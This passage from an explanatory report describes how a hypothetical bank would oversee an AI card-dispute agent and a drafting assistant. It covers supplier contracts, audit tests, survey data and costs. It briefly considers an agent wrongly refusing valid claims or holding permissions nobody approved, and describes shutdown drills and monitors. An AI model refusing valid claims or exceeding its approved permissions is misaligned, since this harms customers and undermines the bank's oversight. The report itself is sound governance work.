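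The most common arrangement in McKinsey's survey, at 43% of banks, is a central team that sets priorities and supports the teams that develop AI. At another 25%, a central team develops all generative and agentic AI, and at 32% each area works on its own. These figures describe who builds AI, and oversight may be arranged differently.

At the hypothetical bank, a small central office could maintain what every agent needs, such as the register, the gateway and the standard contract terms. The existing departments would make decisions in their own fields, and the head of card disputes would still be responsible for the dispute agent.

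### When the model is bought

The bank is still responsible for the results of the assistant and the agent, even though it cannot inspect the supplier's model they run on or stop the supplier from retiring it.

Under the October 2026 guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet two sections of the guidelines from October 2027 and two more by October 2028. The earlier date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the later one to controls over the AI life cycle and the capabilities they require, according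 to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

SR 26-2 takes a similar approach to vendor models, although it excludes generative AI. The US agencies advise banks to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, to have their own staff or outsiders validate it, and to keep monitoring its results. A bank can do much of this for a purchased credit score, but it will rarely learn much about the data behind a language model. Suppliers tend to decline to give details of training data, partly because they consider the details commercially sensitive, according to a Fintech News Singapore article on a handbook by a MAS-led group of 24 institutions and partners.

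A bank that cannot get enough information from an AI supplier can test the product more itself. In its 2025 draft, MAS proposed that institutions test purchased AI in their own setting with their own data, and test further where the supplier discloses too little, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The Financial Stability Board also suggests starting with low-risk uses or having people supervise the system more closely. It calls such substitutes "sub-optimal" and accepts that an institution may have to do without a product if none of them reduces the risk enough.

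### What to ask for in the contract

The periods in this table are illustrative, and the last column is an estimate, because terms vary between suppliers.

| Term | What the bank should ask for | Why the dispute agent needs it | What a small customer can probably get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The exact model version stays unchanged and available for 12 months | Test results stay valid | A choice of dated versions, with no say over how long they last |
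| Notice of changes | 60 days' warning before the supplier changes or retires a model, or adds AI to other software | The bank has time to retest | A notice clause, if it asks |
| Access to logs | The supplier's records of the bank's requests, including any answers it blocked | Investigators can fill gaps in a run | Little beyond what comes back with each answer |
| Incident reports | A report within 24 hours of any fault or breach that could affect the bank | The bank can stop the agent sooner | Public status notices, and whatever the law requires |
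| Test rights | Permission to attack the agent in tests, and an audit of the supplier | Injection tests don't breach the supplier's terms | Permission to test its own setup, and a certificate instead of an audit |

Fintech News Singapore reports that most suppliers will accept a clause requiring them to give notice of changes, but it gives no figures. The handbook also includes the AI Card, a standard form on which suppliers describe a model's intended use, limits, monitoring and training data. A small bank that sends every supplier the same form can at least compare their answers, including any refusals to answer.

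Certificates and shared audits, in which several customers pay for one inspection, cost a company less than inspecting a supplier alone. But a certificate mainly covers how the supplier manages AI in general, so it won't show whether the dispute agent refuses valid claims.

US regulators know that small banks bargain from a weak position. In *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), the OCC asked about community banks' difficulties with supplier negotiations, contract terms and oversight. It also asked how it could help banks share information about suppliers' performance and terms, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) includes a proposal, dated 11 September, for new guidance on third-party risk.

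Compensation is unlikely to cover a serious failure. According to the American Banker piece, supplier contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Even if the supplier received the full $0.40 cost of each dispute, a year's fees would be about $292,000, which would cover just over three days of wrong refunds at the agent's $90,000 daily cap. Insurance may not cover the rest, because US insurers can now use a standard clause to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

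A small customer that can win only one or two concessions should therefore put fixed versions and notice of changes ahead of compensation. It can make up for some of the missing terms by keeping its own logs and rerunning stored disputes every night to detect unannounced changes.

### Tests for an auditor

Internal audit can try out the bank's controls instead of only reading its policies.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result that shows failure |
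|---|---|---|
| Find agents in the register | Picks 20 agents from network traffic and looks up each one | Any agent is missing, or its listed owner has left |
| Rebuild a run | Picks a refund from the payment system and reconstructs the case from the log | The auditor cannot tell which rules the agent read or what allowed the payment |
| Plant errors | Adds 20 false refund requests over several weeks, without telling the approvers | The approvers catch 15 or fewer |
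| Time a shutdown | Has the employee on duty stop the agent without warning | The payment or mail system records a new action by the agent more than two minutes after the decision |
| Compare permissions | Compares the agent's live permissions with the approved ones | The agent has any permission that nobody approved, even one it has never used |

The starting point matters in the first two tests. An auditor who picked agents from the register would find only registered ones, and one who picked a run from the log would miss any refund that was never logged. A random sample can also miss unregistered agents by chance. If 10% of the bank's agents were unregistered, 20 random picks would include none of them about 12% of the time.

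The threshold for planted errors allows for chance. An approver who catches 90% of errors on average would catch 15 or fewer out of 20 only about 4% of the time. The auditor should plant errors that look different from the ones the bank plants every day, because approvers may have learned to recognise those.

An unregistered agent is the most serious finding, because the bank may not have applied any of its other controls to it. The auditor should ask why the searches missed it, since they may have missed others for the same reason.

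### How many companies have such arrangements

The most detailed figures come from McKinsey, which sells advice on the subject. It surveyed European banks on what they had done about generative AI.

| Arrangement | In place | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Updated definition of a model | 32% | 32% |
| Updated model governance | 29% | 36% |
| Dedicated validation team, also covering agents | 25% | 14% |
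| Validation standards and procedures | 18% | 32% |
| Dedicated validation tools | 4% | 43% |

The sample may be small. All these percentages are consistent with a survey of 28 banks, in which case the 4% with dedicated tools would be a single bank. American Banker cites another consultancy, Deloitte, which found that only 21% of companies had a mature way of governing agents, though close to three-quarters planned to deploy them within two years.

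The Financial Stability Board is more independent but gives no percentages. In its case studies, some large international banks keep central registers that list each agent's tools, while other banks with less AI still use spreadsheets. McKinsey counts rules, teams and tools, so even a bank with all five arrangements might fail the auditor's tests.

### Whether oversight costs more than the agent saves

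All this work could cost more than the agent saves. Settling the hypothetical bank's 2,000 daily disputes by hand would cost $20,000 a day at $40 an hour. The table assumes that testing, security and audit take four full-time specialists at $100 an hour.

| Cost of using the agent | Per day |
|---|---|
| Running the agent, at $0.40 a case | $800 |
| Approvals, sampled runs and the monitor's flags (9 hours) | $360 |
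| Disputes that staff settle to stay in practice (25 hours) | $1,000 |
| Four specialists | $2,800 |
| Total | $4,960 |

The bank saves about $15,000 a day, not counting the cost of software for the gateway and logs. Even if it kept 20 employees only to approve and check the agent's work and stand in for it, the total cost would be about $9,200 a day, less than half the cost of doing the work by hand.

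For a small bank, the objection is much stronger. With 50 disputes a day, manual work costs $500 a day, so four specialists would cost more than five times what the agent could save. If the other costs rose in proportion to the number of disputes, the agent would break even at about 310 disputes a day.

The usual reply is proportionality. The Financial Stability Board would let smaller institutions apply only the practices relevant to them, and follow simpler processes for low-risk uses. But a small bank that can't maintain the controls on an agent that pays refunds has to reduce what the agent can do rather than skip the controls, because a leaked file harms the customer as much there as at a large bank.

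If the small bank's agent only recommends decisions and an employee approves each one, 50 approvals at three minutes each take 2.5 hours and cost $100, plus $20 for running the agent. That leaves up to $380 a day for lighter testing and for protecting the files the agent reads. If employees start approving without reading, or if the lighter controls cost more than $380 a day, the bank should keep settling disputes by hand.

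Large companies can also spread the cost across several agents. Once the hypothetical bank has a register, a gateway and a test system for the dispute agent, it can reuse them for its next agent. ASIFMA's request that regulators avoid duplicate processes makes sense for the same reason. A bank that already reviews suppliers' security can add questions about AI to that review.

### The assistant and the agent compared

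The bank's own two systems need very different amounts of oversight.

| Measure | Drafting assistant | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Register | One entry for the use, in Tier 3 | One entry for the type of agent, with every tool and limit, in Tier 2 |
| Testing | Sample letters and reworded requests, with people checking the facts | Ordinary, rare and hostile disputes, many of them repeated, then 5% of live cases |
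| Permissions | Reads accounts and writes drafts | Credentials for one case at a time, limits on refunds, and rules on emails |
| Approval | An employee reads every letter | An employee approves refunds above $500 and unusual actions |
| Log | The draft, the letter sent and the model version | Every tool call, with what allowed it and what it changed |
| Monitoring | Corrections, complaints and a sample of letters | Daily metrics, 50 random runs and a monitor that can hold payments |
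| Stopping | Staff write the letters themselves | Cancelled credentials, a staff queue, repairs and regular drills |
| Supplier contract | Fixed version and notice of changes | All five terms |
| Audit | A check of the register entry and some letters | All five tests |

The assistant needs less mainly because an employee reads each letter before it goes out. If the bank let the assistant email letters to customers without that check, the assistant's autonomy rating would rise from 1 to 5 and its tool score from 3 to 8. Its total under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would rise from 4.2 to 18.2, putting it in Tier 2 with the dispute agent.
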